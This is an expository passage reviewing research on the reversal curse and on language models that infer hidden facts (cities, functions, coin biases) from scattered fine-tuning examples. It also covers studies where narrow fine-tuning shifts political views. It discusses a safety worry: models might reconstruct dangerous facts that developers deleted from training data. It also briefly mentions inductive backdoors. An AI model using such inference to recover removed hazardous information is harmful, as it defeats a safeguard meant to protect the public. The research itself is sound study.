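If the gradient account is right, a fix has to make the model predict A from B during training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by adding a reversed copy of every training text. Their most successful versions reverse the word order but keep names intact, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise".

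On the biographies, this raised accuracy from 0 to 99 percent when the model had to give the full name from all the details. Reversing the order of all the words, including those within names, left accuracy at 0. That model was trained on names with the surname first, and it scored 99.3 percent when asked for the surname alone.

Even the successful version scored 0 when the question gave only the person's birth date. In a backwards biography the name comes after all the other details, so the model practises predicting it from all of them together, not from the birth date alone.

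Reverse training produced small gains on questions about real people. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With one try per question, accuracy was 0.9 percent after ordinary training and 3.6 percent after reverse training that used the same amount of computation.

### Filling in blanks

Another way to train the missing direction is to hide part of a sentence and have the model fill it in from the words on both sides. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, used GLM, an open-weight model that can be trained both this way and on ordinary next-token prediction. They fine-tuned it on sentences that put the invented celebrities' names before their descriptions, then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. They also adapted Llama-1 to a form of blank-filling.

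| Model | Next-token training | Blank-filling |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | 0% | 88% |
| GLM 10B | 0% | 74% |
| Llama-1 7B | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-1 13B | 0% | 72% |

The GLM rows are probably the best evidence on the cause, since the model and the facts are the same and only the training objective differs. But the objective is evidently not the only thing that matters, because blank-filling did not fix the opposite case, where the description came first in training and the question gave the name and asked for the description. In that case, blank-filling made the right description more probable but did not noticeably increase the number of correct answers. Lv and colleagues guess that models treat a name as having many possible descriptions, which makes it hard to pick one.

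In the toy table, restoring "___ is the director of the film" raises W(Daphne, film), exactly the score that the reverse question needs. One difficulty remains, because in training the film stands to the right of the blank and in the question it comes before the answer. Jeon and colleagues worked out how the learning can carry over in masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order. In a one-layer model of this kind, the film's contribution to the score for Daphne is

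α · Y(Daphne, film).

Here α is how strongly the blank attends to the film, which depends on their positions, and Y is a stored association that does not depend on position. Training with the film on the right increases Y, and the model can use the larger Y when the film is on the left if the blank still attends to it strongly enough. The proof covers only one layer, but two full-sized models showed patterns consistent with it.

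One of these is LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion weights. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested it and GPT-4o, a closed model, on lines of famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o scored 82.7 at giving the next line and 34.3 at giving the previous one. LLaDA scored much lower on the next line, at 48.8, but higher on the previous one, at 42.4.

### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions could hold one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found evidence for two. It compared BERT-Large, an older model trained to fill blanks, with the open-weight Gemma 3 4B, which was shown a masked copy of each sentence followed by the complete one. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86.4 percent accuracy in reverse and Gemma reached 45.0 percent. Both fell to 0 percent when the training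 was repeated without ever masking A, though B and other words were still masked.

Next they examined the models' internal activity just before each one answered. If "A is B" and "B is A" were one fact, the activity should be similar for the two questions, but it was far apart. They also looked for a consistent change in activity between any fact and its reverse, by training a simple classifier to distinguish fact-and-reverse pairs from pairs of different facts. In Gemma, the change from a fact to its reverse resembled the change to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it was hard to distinguish from the change to another fact about the same A.

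The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection might exist, and the distance measurements were averaged over just 20 facts in fairly small models. Still, the result is consistent with the toy table, where W(film, Daphne) and W(Daphne, film) are different entries. It also doesn't conflict with the storage that Jeon and colleagues describe, because their Y(Daphne, film) is used with two word orders, but only to get from the film to Daphne.

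Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, seem at first to have solved the problem without adding reversed facts to the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sentences about 100 invented couples, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then answered correctly about half the time when asked for Bob's wife, but almost never did so without the added statements.

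The wording is critical. "The name of Alice is Alice" is just as uninformative as the version that worked, but it had no effect. The successful version trains the model to produce "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob, so it arguably trains the missing direction indirectly. The method also worked poorly on longer names, with accuracy falling from nearly 100 percent for single-token names to 10 percent for three-token names. Still, it shows that the toy model is too strict. In a real network, many associations share the same weights, and the right extra sentences can make a change to one association affect another.

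### When the answer is already on the page

Multiple-choice questions give very different results. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open-weight chat models on the invented celebrities. After name-first training, Llama 3 8B could hardly ever supply the name for a description, scoring 2.7 out of 100, but it picked the right name from a list of four 78.3 percent of the time. After description-first training, it scored 86.1 when it had to supply the name but only 31.4 percent on the multiple-choice version, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

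Oddly, showing a model the correct answer can make it answer wrongly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100 percent of cases. A model that starts from "Uriah Hawthorne" has to recall the description from the name, which it didn't learn to do from description-first training. Training for 20 epochs instead of 3 didn't help.

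They take the success after name-first training as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent. The model may instead go through the four names, recall each one's description in the trained direction, and pick the name whose description matches. This explanation assumes less, because it requires no link from description to name, and it also explains the failure after description-first training.

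Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also scored four candidate names, but without showing them to the model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they could fine-tune one of the company's closed models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compare the probabilities it gave to the names. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, the model scored close to zero in reverse, well below chance, because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce. It scored nearly perfectly when it was given the entire training set in its prompt instead.

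A language model then wrote rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences. Fine-tuning on these together with the original sentences did about as well as having everything in the prompt. This remedy is practical because a model can write the reversed sentences itself, but it works by putting "B is A" into the training data.

Lampinen and colleagues found some reversal without such help when they trained models on a file describing a whole system of animals and objects under nonsense names. A model trained on the equivalent of "birds include eagles" did better than chance on "eagles are a type of bird". Other sentences, such as "eagles have wings", may have given it an indirect route. An isolated fact about Daphne Barrington offers no such route. This difference may partly explain why models in *Connecting the Dots* could invert functions they had learned from many examples, which otherwise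 seems to contradict the reversal curse.

### Newer closed models

The gap persists in newer models, at least when researchers question them without fine-tuning. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked that a model could complete a fact in its original passage, then asked about it in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on the reverse questions.

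None of the models did worse on the reverse questions in multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. Their data can't really establish this, because a model that sees the options can work forwards from each one, as Lin's models probably did. Written reasoning might help similarly, by letting a model propose names and check them, though Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps the model recall what it has stored.

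GPT-5's 9-point gap is much smaller than GPT-3's fall from 96.7 percent to 0.1 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Wikipedia facts may well occur in both orders in GPT-5's training data, and only an experiment with invented facts can rule that out. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the most recent closed model known to have failed such an experiment. No one appears to have published a repeat on GPT-4o or any later OpenAI model.

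## Inferring a hidden city, function or variable from scattered examples

The training files in the reversal experiments stated every fact outright. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether a model can learn a fact that its training file never states. The study grew out of a worry about a simple safety measure, deleting dangerous information from the training data. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, a 2024 podcast interview, Evans gave the example of a developer who crosses out the same dangerous fact in thousands of documents. Each document still reveals a little about the missing words, and a human detective with enough of them might work out what they were. A model that could do the same would come out of training knowing the fact and able to use it. (Deleting the documents entirely might make this a lot harder, he said.)

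### The formal setup

Formally, the latent z is an element of some set Z, such as the set of all cities. The training documents come from one function of z, written φ_T, and the test questions from another, φ_E:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

A task tests inductive out-of-context reasoning if the model can do well on Q only by having learned z from the training documents, none of which are in its prompt.

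The definition depends on φ_T and φ_E being different enough. A model trained on distances from City 50337 might estimate another distance by interpolating between those it has seen, without identifying the city. It can't answer a question about the local food by interpolating, and that question also requires knowledge from pretraining because the training file contains nothing about food. In some test questions, which the researchers call reflection questions, the model has to state z itself.

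The score on a question is the probability that the model gives the right answer. For one-letter answers, OpenAI's service reports this probability directly. For longer answers, the researchers estimated it by asking the same question repeatedly, up to 100 times when the answer was the name of a city. They also computed baselines for how often a model would be right without having learned z.

The study has five tasks, in which the hidden information is a city, a function, the values of variables, the bias of a coin, or an unnamed mixture of two functions.

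### Five cities known only by number

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each labelled with a random five-digit number. For each one, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not locate it from nearby cities alone. They wrote one question about the distance to each known city and one about the compass direction, each in five phrasings, for a total of 5,000 examples per hidden city. Another 45 examples per city compared it with the other hidden cities and with itself. The full dataset had 25,225 examples.

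The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance, converted about half of the distances to miles, and rounded the results to the nearest hundred. The errors keep the model from finding exact matches among distances it memorised in pretraining. In both training and testing, a system message described the model as working for a GPS company that gives every city a unique ID. The model therefore didn't have to discover that the IDs stood for real cities, only which cities they were.

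In the researchers' example, City 50337 is Paris. One training example puts it 11,800 km from Santiago and another 16,900 km from Sydney. The true distances are 11,628 km (CityExtremes, *Closest and Farthest Cities from Paris*) and 16,961 km (CityDistance, *Distance from Paris to Major Cities*). The added error and rounding can shift a figure by up to 250 km, so each example means the city could be anywhere in a ring 500 km wide. The table gives approximate distances for five candidates.

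| Candidate | To Sydney | To Santiago | To Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16,960 km | 11,630 km | 5,260 km |
| London | 16,990 km | 11,670 km | 5,470 km |
| Edinburgh | 16,880 km | 11,800 km | 5,760 km |
| Halifax, Canada | 16,820 km | 8,710 km | 10,080 km |
| Freetown, Sierra Leone | 16,770 km | 7,640 km | 7,450 km |

The Sydney figure fits all five cities. The Santiago figure eliminates Halifax and Freetown, but Edinburgh fits both figures better than Paris does. A third figure, say 5,300 km to Dubai, eliminates Edinburgh but not London. London is only 344 km from Paris, so separating the two takes many more distances, enough for the errors to average out. A statistician with all 500 distances could place the city to within about 10 km.

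Fine-tuning made one pass through the file in batches of 32 examples that mixed all five cities, updating GPT-3.5's weights about 790 times. No batch contained all 500 distances.

The researchers trained ten GPT-3.5 models in this way, each with different city numbers, phrasings and order. For new cities at least 2,000 km away, the models' distances were off by 283 km on average, and their compass directions were always right. They did worse on cities closer than 2,000 km, and when asked for the distance between a hidden city and the same city under its real name. The researchers think the models had trouble producing distances outside the range in the training file. A model might therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still give the wrong distance between the two.

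When asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. Word association can't explain this, because no training example mentions City 50337 together with Paris or any other known city within 2,000 km. A model that repeated the names it had seen near the number would name a distant city. The models could also pick the right city from a list of five in the same country, such as Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice.

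The food question adds a hop, since the model has to get from the number to the country and from the country to a dish. It offers five dishes, and one version for City 50337 lists boeuf bourguignon alongside beef Wellington, a German butter cake, and specialities from Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The models gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent, where guessing would give 20. As with Nadia's favourite programming language, only the first of the two facts is invented, which makes them easier to combine. Training may also have made "City 50337" nearly equivalent to "Paris" inside the model, in which case asking about its food is little harder than asking about the food of Paris.

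All five hidden cities are famous, which matters because GPT-3.5 seems to have picked a famous city that roughly fitted the distances. That is easier than working out a location. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the training file included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

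### Nineteen functions with random names

In the second task, the hidden rule is an arithmetic function. The researchers took 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, x mod 2 and x/3 rounded down, and gave each a random name of six lowercase letters. Each training example is a short Python program, and the model has to reply with its output. In one, a function named kwoats takes −75 and returns −19, which fits both dividing by 4 and rounding down, and adding 56. Another example in which kwoats takes 40 and returns 10 would rule out the addition.

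The file contained 96,000 examples. About half applied one function to one whole number between −99 and 98, or about 13 examples for each pair of function and input. The rest combined functions, using only 8 of the 19. The researchers again trained ten GPT-3.5 models.

They then asked each model to write a function's definition in Python, and ran the code to check it. The models could define most of the simple functions, but accuracy varied. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time and x + 5 essentially never. For x + 5 they often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which is the right kind of function with the wrong number. The researchers don't know why the two results differ so much, but suggest that the other functions in the file, the way the model splits text into tokens, or noise may have played a part. Random names also caused errors, as when some names beginning with "py"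 led the model to print the label and memory address that Python shows for a function instead of its definition.

Functions that multiply and then add, such as −5x + 3, were harder. But in a forum post announcing the study, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues list 3x + 2 among the functions that GPT-3.5 could define.

In reply to a reader of the post, one of the researchers checked whether a model's predictions agree with the definition it writes and found little connection. Across models and functions, the correlation between accurate predictions on inputs outside the training range and correct definitions was about 0.16. One model got 82 percent of such predictions right for the function 1.75x, but when asked for a definition, it multiplied x by 1.5, 2, 2.8 or 3.5, among other answers. Its predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted its own definitions. A model can evidently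 use a rule that it describes wrongly, so it probably doesn't compute its answers from the definition it would write down.

The models were weak at combining functions they had not practised combining. Their accuracy beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when they had to feed one function's output into another, and by 20 points when they had to add or subtract two outputs. Both gains are statistically significant. The models could not do this test without training on the same type of question, so the training file included such questions with different functions. No other test in the study required this.

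The smaller gain for feeding one function into another is consistent with the trouble models have chaining two invented facts. A model has to finish computing g before it can start f in f(g(x)), whereas it can compute both at once in f(x) + g(x). Part of the 6-point gain may not come from combining functions. One of the 19 functions returns its input unchanged, so a model that ignored it would still get f(g(x)) right whenever g was that function.

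### Inverting a function despite the reversal curse

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to run functions backwards. In one question, a function named qwyxbb returned −76, and the model had to give a possible input. The function subtracts 1, so the answer is −75. GPT-3.5 could often do this, although every training example gave the input before the output. By contrast, a model that had learned the name and film of Daphne Barrington in one order showed no sign of having learned the reverse.

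*Connecting the Dots* offers two reasons for the difference. A simple function is a regular relationship, whereas the link between an invented celebrity and an invented film is arbitrary. The model also learned to invert functions during pretraining.

The second reason is probably the main one. Suppose training has linked the name "qwyxbb" to subtracting 1. The question contains the name, so the model can use this link in the direction it learned. Getting from −76 to −75 is then ordinary arithmetic, which pretraining covered many times in both directions. Pretraining could not help in the same way with Daphne's film.

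A better comparison with the reversal curse would describe a function and ask for its random name. The researchers asked, for example, which of five names stands for x + 5, and GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline. But all five names were in the prompt, so the model could recall what each one stood for and pick the match, as in the multiple-choice tests on the invented celebrities. The results don't show that GPT-3.5 could have produced the name unaided, so they are compatible with the reversal curse.

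Some readers of the forum post found the function results unsurprising. One argued that GPT-3.5 already represents concepts like "subtract 176" internally, so fine-tuning only has to connect the new name to the concept. This reader thought the model had learned how to write definitions and invert functions in pretraining, and that "reasoning" overstated what happened. Evans gave a similar explanation in the interview, though he thought it needed more work. Someone replied to the reader that the models predicted outputs much more reliably than they described functions, so a model that can apply a function can't necessarily describe it.

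The hardest part is finding the right idea to connect to the examples, since no single example identifies it and the model never sees them side by side. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt of an untrained GPT-3.5, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models settle on the hidden value during training, rather than recalling examples and solving the problem when asked. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that many results of this kind can be explained by a steering vector, a fixed direction that fine-tuning adds to the model's internal activations.

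### Variables known only through odd and even sums

In the third task, the hidden values are as simple as possible. There are eight variables with random five-letter names, and four of them equal 1 and four equal 0. Each training example is a Python program that adds up four, five or six variables, sometimes using the same one more than once, and prints 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. In symbols, if variable i has the value zᵢ and appears nᵢ times, the program prints

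y = (n₁z₁ + n₂z₂ + … + n₈z₈) mod 2.

The file contained 32,000 of these programs, and GPT-3.5 went through it once. The researchers then asked for the value of a single variable.

Suppose a program adds A, B, C and D modulo 2 and prints 1. This example alone gives no information about any single variable, because whether A is 0 or 1, the other three can make the sum odd, and the same is true of B, C and D. If a second program adds the same four variables and E, and prints 0, then E must be 1. With enough examples, this kind of subtraction gives all eight values. The general method is Gaussian elimination, which needs a number of random examples roughly proportional to the number of variables (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*).

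Neural networks find such problems much harder because they learn by small adjustments. Until a network has learned something about B, C and D, shifting towards A = 1 improves its predictions on about half of the examples and worsens them on the other half, so training doesn't move it either way. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes an earlier proof that the gradient is essentially the same whichever variables count towards the sum. Shoshani and Shamir proved for a simple network that the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that count. Parity is still a standard example of a hard target in recent theoretical papers, such as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026).

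The version given to GPT-3.5 is far easier than this theory suggests. Eight variables allow only 256 combinations of values, while the theorem for the simple network starts at 30 variables. Repeated variables also make the task easier, because a variable that appears twice adds an even number and drops out. For example, a program that prints (B + B + A + C + C) mod 2 prints the value of A. By a simple count, 18 percent of the five-variable programs reduce to a single variable in this way. If the three lengths are equally common, that is nearly 2,000 of the 32,000 examples. The model still has to learn that pairs cancel, but many of the examples directly give the value of a single variable.

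GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, whether the question was a line of Python or in plain English. It could also use the values in other ways, such as dividing a variable by 3, deciding which of two words a program prints, or saying whether two variables are equal. Fine-tuning on only 0s and 1s had made the model less able to give other kinds of answers, so for some of these questions the researchers first had to show it a few solved examples. The examples used other variables, whose values were in the prompt, so they showed the answer format without revealing any of the hidden values.

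### Unreliable results on simple problems

The researchers report in the paper that performance varied widely and depended on how they worded the prompt, especially in the harder tasks. In the forum post, they say that nearly every task they tried worked, but that they had chosen tasks they expected to work and had adjusted the difficulty until they did. The scores therefore show that the ability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would infer a hidden fact from data not designed for the purpose.

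The ability is still unreliable in newer models. In an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, GPT-4.1 had to infer a hidden rule from its training file. It succeeded in some training runs but failed in others that differed only in random seed.

Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that 2024 models could infer anything dangerous in this way, because the problems were simple and the results were brittle. Evans also told The Cognitive Revolution that the abilities were "not that impressive", though they had surprised him. Most of the alignment researchers he had asked beforehand had expected the experiments to fail.

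He also pointed to a limit that may matter more than model size. Training rewards a model for finding a hidden rule only if the rule improves its predictions, which requires the model to apply the rule without writing out any steps. This is easy for 3x + 1. Newton's laws are also short, but using them to predict a planet's position takes a long calculation, and a model that can't do it silently gains little from discovering them. Researchers can check for this in advance by putting the rule in the prompt and testing whether the model can apply it without writing out steps. If it fails even after practice, it almost certainly won't learn the rule from scattered examples.

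Real training data differs from these files in ways that could make hidden facts harder or easier to infer. Each file had a single narrow subject, and in most of the tasks every clue about a hidden value carried the same name, such as City 50337. In pretraining data, the clues about a deleted fact would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents, probably without a common label, which should make them harder to combine. But they would also come in many more forms, which may help a model generalise, much as paraphrases helped GPT-3 learn about Pangolin. Evans suggested scattering such clues through the data for a full pretraining run and then asking the model what it had worked out, but customers of a fine-tuning service can't run that experiment on a closed model.

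## Ruling out prior knowledge, guessing and surface shortcuts

A fine-tuned model that outputs "Paris" for City 50337 may not have inferred the answer, because Paris is a good guess for any unnamed city. *Connecting the Dots* had to rule out this and several other shortcuts before crediting GPT-3.5 with an inference. The table lists each shortcut with the paper's main control against it.

| Shortcut | Example | Control |
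|---|---|---|
| Popular default answer | Saying "Paris" about every hidden city | Ask the same question about the other hidden names |
| Memorised match | Recognising 16,961 km as the distance from Paris to Sydney | Errors of up to 200 km, then rounding |
| Nearby landmark | Locating a city by its short distance to Brussels | No known city within 2,000 km |
| Telling name | Guessing that "addfive" adds 5 | Random names |
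| Familiar function | Writing x + 1 because it is common in code | Constants of up to 1,000 |
| Recall at test time | Remembering many distances and working out the city when asked | Put such examples in an untrained model's prompt |

### Asking about the wrong name

The natural baseline, the same model before fine-tuning, is too easy to beat on open questions. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning has never seen the name "rkadzu", so it often refuses to say what the function computes and scores close to zero. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the score just by making the model guess more often, without teaching it anything about the function.

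The researchers used the fine-tuned model as its own comparison. To test whether it had learned that a certain name stands for x + 14, they asked it to define that name and measured how often it answered correctly. For the baseline, they asked about other names from the file and measured how often it still answered "x + 14".

Suppose the model has learned which 19 functions occur in the file but has not linked any of them to a name. It gives definition f with some probability q(f), whichever name is in the question. If it always gives one of the 19 definitions, its average score is

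(1/19) · Σ q(f) = 1/19, or about 5.3 percent,

and the baseline is the same. A model that answers "x + 14" every time gets one function entirely right and 18 wrong, which also comes to 1 in 19. To beat the baseline, the model's answers have to depend on the name. The baseline is lower, and so more lenient, if the model sometimes gives irrelevant replies.

By the same arithmetic, the baseline for naming the five hidden cities can't exceed 20 percent, far below the models' 56 percent.

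For multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which picks a letter even when it would refuse to answer an open question. This comparison shows how much the model favours Paris over Lyon or Toulouse before it is trained on any distances.

When the answer options are France and its neighbours, even a model that hasn't been fine-tuned tends to pick France, the country in the middle. The researchers therefore built the list around Belgium, offering France alongside the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also presented the five options in all 120 possible orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not help.

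### What noise, random names and large constants exclude

The added error prevents exact matches, but a model could still link City 50337 to Paris using distances memorised in pretraining, because 200 km is small compared with the 11,600 km from Paris to Santiago. No single noisy distance identifies the city, so the model would have to compare many of them, which is arguably the inference the task is meant to test.

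The 2,000 km gap is a stronger control because it removes an entire kind of clue. The researchers chose each distant city by picking a country at random and then taking its largest city not yet on the list, so that countries with many cities would not dominate the file.

Random names carry little information about the answer. The city, function and variable names also changed with each training run, so a chance resemblance between a name and the answer in one run would have little effect on the average. The coin task used the same four names in every run, such as KLS and MPQ, but varied which coin had which bias.

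GPT-3.5 might still do well on functions such as x − 1 because it has seen them so often. The researchers therefore trained it on another 20 functions that each add or subtract a constant, from x − 851 to x + 883. It could define and invert functions even with constants as large as 883, which it can't have seen nearly as often.

This test rules out familiarity with the particular function, but it requires the model to combine less evidence than the original test did. Every function in the new file adds or subtracts a constant. Once a model has learned this, it can identify a function from one example, since an input of 100 and an output of 983 can only mean x + 883. In the original file, the same pair of numbers could fit several kinds of function.

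### Telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin

A model could mostly solve the city, function and variable tasks from a handful of well-chosen examples, so it might rely on a few that it happens to remember. This is much harder in the coin task, where each training example reports a single flip of a named coin, for instance as the output of a program that prints "success" if the flip matches a bet. Every file has four coins: two fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The biased coins land on their favoured side 70 percent of the time for half of the models and 80 percent for the other half.

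The researchers then asked whether a coin was more likely to have landed heads 70 times or 80 times in 100 flips. To see how much evidence this takes, suppose someone flips a coin n times and has to decide whether its chance of heads is 0.7 or 0.8. The number of heads has a mean of 0.7n or 0.8n, and a standard deviation of

√(0.7 · 0.3 · n) ≈ 0.458√n or √(0.8 · 0.2 · n) = 0.4√n.

For large n, both distributions are close to normal. The best simple rule is to pick a cutoff between the two means and choose 0.8 if the number of heads is above it. A normal variable lands more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10 percent of the time, and equally often that far below it. To be right 90 percent of the time for either coin, the cutoff must therefore lie 1.28 standard deviations above the lower mean and 1.28 below the higher one. The gap between the means has to be large enough for both:

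0.1n = 1.28 · (0.458 + 0.4) · √n, so √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121.

The cutoff is then about 91 heads. The researchers' exact calculation gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95 percent confidence. These figures assume independent random flips, whereas the training file had exactly the intended proportions. They would still roughly apply to a model that retained only a small random part of the file.

The models were trained on 1,500 examples per coin for four epochs. All of them preferred the answer 80, even those trained on 0.7 coins, so they did poorly in absolute terms. But the models trained on 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could identify the kind of coin from the strength of this preference alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

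If the dividing line was chosen after the results were known, that might matter, but not enough to explain the GPT-3.5 figure. With 12 models of each kind and preferences unrelated to the coins, even the best possible line would sort 22 or more of the 24 models correctly only about once in 10,000 tries. For GPT-4, a perfect split of eight models would happen by chance once in 70 tries, so that result is much weaker evidence on its own.

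The models may prefer 80 because training exaggerated the coins' biases. When the researchers measured how often the models predicted each side, 0.7 had become about 0.82 and 0.8 about 0.97. A model that has learned 0.82 and answers "80" is describing its own predictions quite well. Rescoring the answers against the learned biases was inconclusive. GPT-4 did better at writing out a coin's probability, GPT-3.5 did worse, and the multiple-choice scores did not change.

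The researchers don't know why the biases grew. Earlier training on human feedback may have made the models overconfident, or OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning procedure may do something unexpected with random data.

So the difference between 70 and 80 percent affected answers to a question that never came up in training. Remembering a few flips could hardly explain that. It's less clear that the models stored anything like a number, since a stronger bias towards heads might just make them more likely to choose the option with more heads.

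GPT-3.5's other results also suggest it had trouble using what it had learned. It beat the baseline when asked which side a coin favours, but it could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. By the same approximation, telling a 0.8 coin from a fair one takes only about 15 flips, so a lack of evidence can't have been the problem. GPT-4 did well on both questions.

### Two functions and no name

The hidden value has a label in the city, function, variable and coin tasks, but not in the mixture task. The label shows the model that there is something to learn, and it may give training a convenient place to store the answer.

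Each training file uses two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 and x/2 rounded down. Each of its 6,000 documents shows three inputs and their outputs under one of the two functions, chosen at random. In one document, the user gives −26, −96 and 93 with an instruction to map the input to the output, and the assistant replies −78, −288 and 279. Another document in the same file might map 76 to 75. Nothing in the file names a function or mentions that there are two. The researchers trained two GPT-3.5 models and one GPT-4 model on each of the ten possible pairs.

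The models learned the training task almost perfectly. On the first input of a document, where nothing shows which function is in use, they split their answers between the two possible outputs. In the main test, the models saw a list of all five functions and had to pick the ones that could have been in use. An answer counted as correct only if it contained both correct functions and no others. A model that always named some pair, regardless of its training, would be right one time in ten on average.

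GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline but was still wrong most of the time. It also did better than the untrained model at saying how many functions there were. This result is harder to interpret because the right answer was 2 for every model. No model was trained on one or three functions to show that the answer depends on the data, so fine-tuning might have made "2" more likely for some unrelated reason. The models could also give the largest or smallest value an output could take, but on that question a model that just continued the training task would be right about half the time.

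The task doesn't remove every cue. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have tied the two functions to the format of the prompt, which would then serve as a kind of label. They reduced this risk by writing "x =" and "y =" in only half of the documents. But they also began the test prompts with a training prompt whose outputs they had blanked out, because this improved the scores. The task does show that a model can report something about the rules behind its training data without a name to look up, though unreliably, at least in GPT-3.5.

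### Recalling examples when asked

Fine-tuned models don't seem to just recall their training examples and solve the puzzle when asked. The main evidence is that GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did badly when given up to 200 examples in its prompt. Without writing out its reasoning, it did no better than the baseline on cities, coins and the odd-and-even sums. With 200 sums in the prompt, it couldn't even predict the result of another one. If GPT-3.5 can't solve the puzzle with the examples in its prompt, it probably can't do so with examples it has to recall first.

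That argument is good but not conclusive, because the model in this test had not been fine-tuned. Thousands of training examples might have made GPT-3.5 better at handling distances or sums in general. A closer test would be to put examples about a new city in the fine-tuned model's prompt and ask it to name the city. The argument is weaker for the two function tasks, because the model without fine-tuning beat the baseline there and was better than the fine-tuned models at some things, such as feeding one function's output into another.

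The comparison is even weaker evidence on whether fine-tuning is the better way to learn. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, compared with up to 200 in the prompt, although increasing that number from 10 to 200 made little difference. The researchers also chose tasks to suit fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts. With city examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than a fine-tuned model.

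Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash largely the same data through fine-tuning and in the prompt, and the model usually did better with the prompt. In one test, the data stated that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. It scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much higher with the data in the prompt. The two studies don't really conflict, because Lampinen's model could read the premises directly, whereas GPT-3.5 had to work out a city from a long list of noisy numbers, which is hard to do in a single forward pass.

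### When the expected inference does not appear

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, by Owen Terry, is a useful check on the successes in *Connecting the Dots* because the expected result did not appear. Terry fine-tuned two copies of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to answer a single question, what its favourite sports team is. He trained one on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. He had predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

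He had registered nine political questions in advance, and the models answered each with a digit from 0 to 9. Both fine-tuned models' answers differed greatly from the original model's. On support for gay marriage, the original answered 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned models sometimes answered 1. But the two had changed in much the same way, and neither leaned clearly left or right. For instance, both had become more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

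This is the same problem as with the untrained baseline in the function task. Comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other tests the prediction, and it shows almost no effect of region. Training on sports teams seems to have changed the models' politics only when they are compared with the original model.

Terry suggests two explanations unrelated to sport. The original model tends to deny having opinions, and the training data consists entirely of opinions, so the fine-tuned models may simply have learned to voice them. The fine-tuned models also became less coherent, which would spread out their answers. One justification for a rating read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A third model trained on favourite colours might have shown how much of the change came from expressing preferences of any kind.

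Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, did find the kind of shift that Terry had expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The right-leaning model moved right on most other topics, such as criminal justice, and the left-leaning one moved left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so the original model would have been a misleading baseline here too.

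They also gave the models two sets of 85 prompts, one probing for hard-right views and the other for hard-left views. A judge model scored how extreme the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1.

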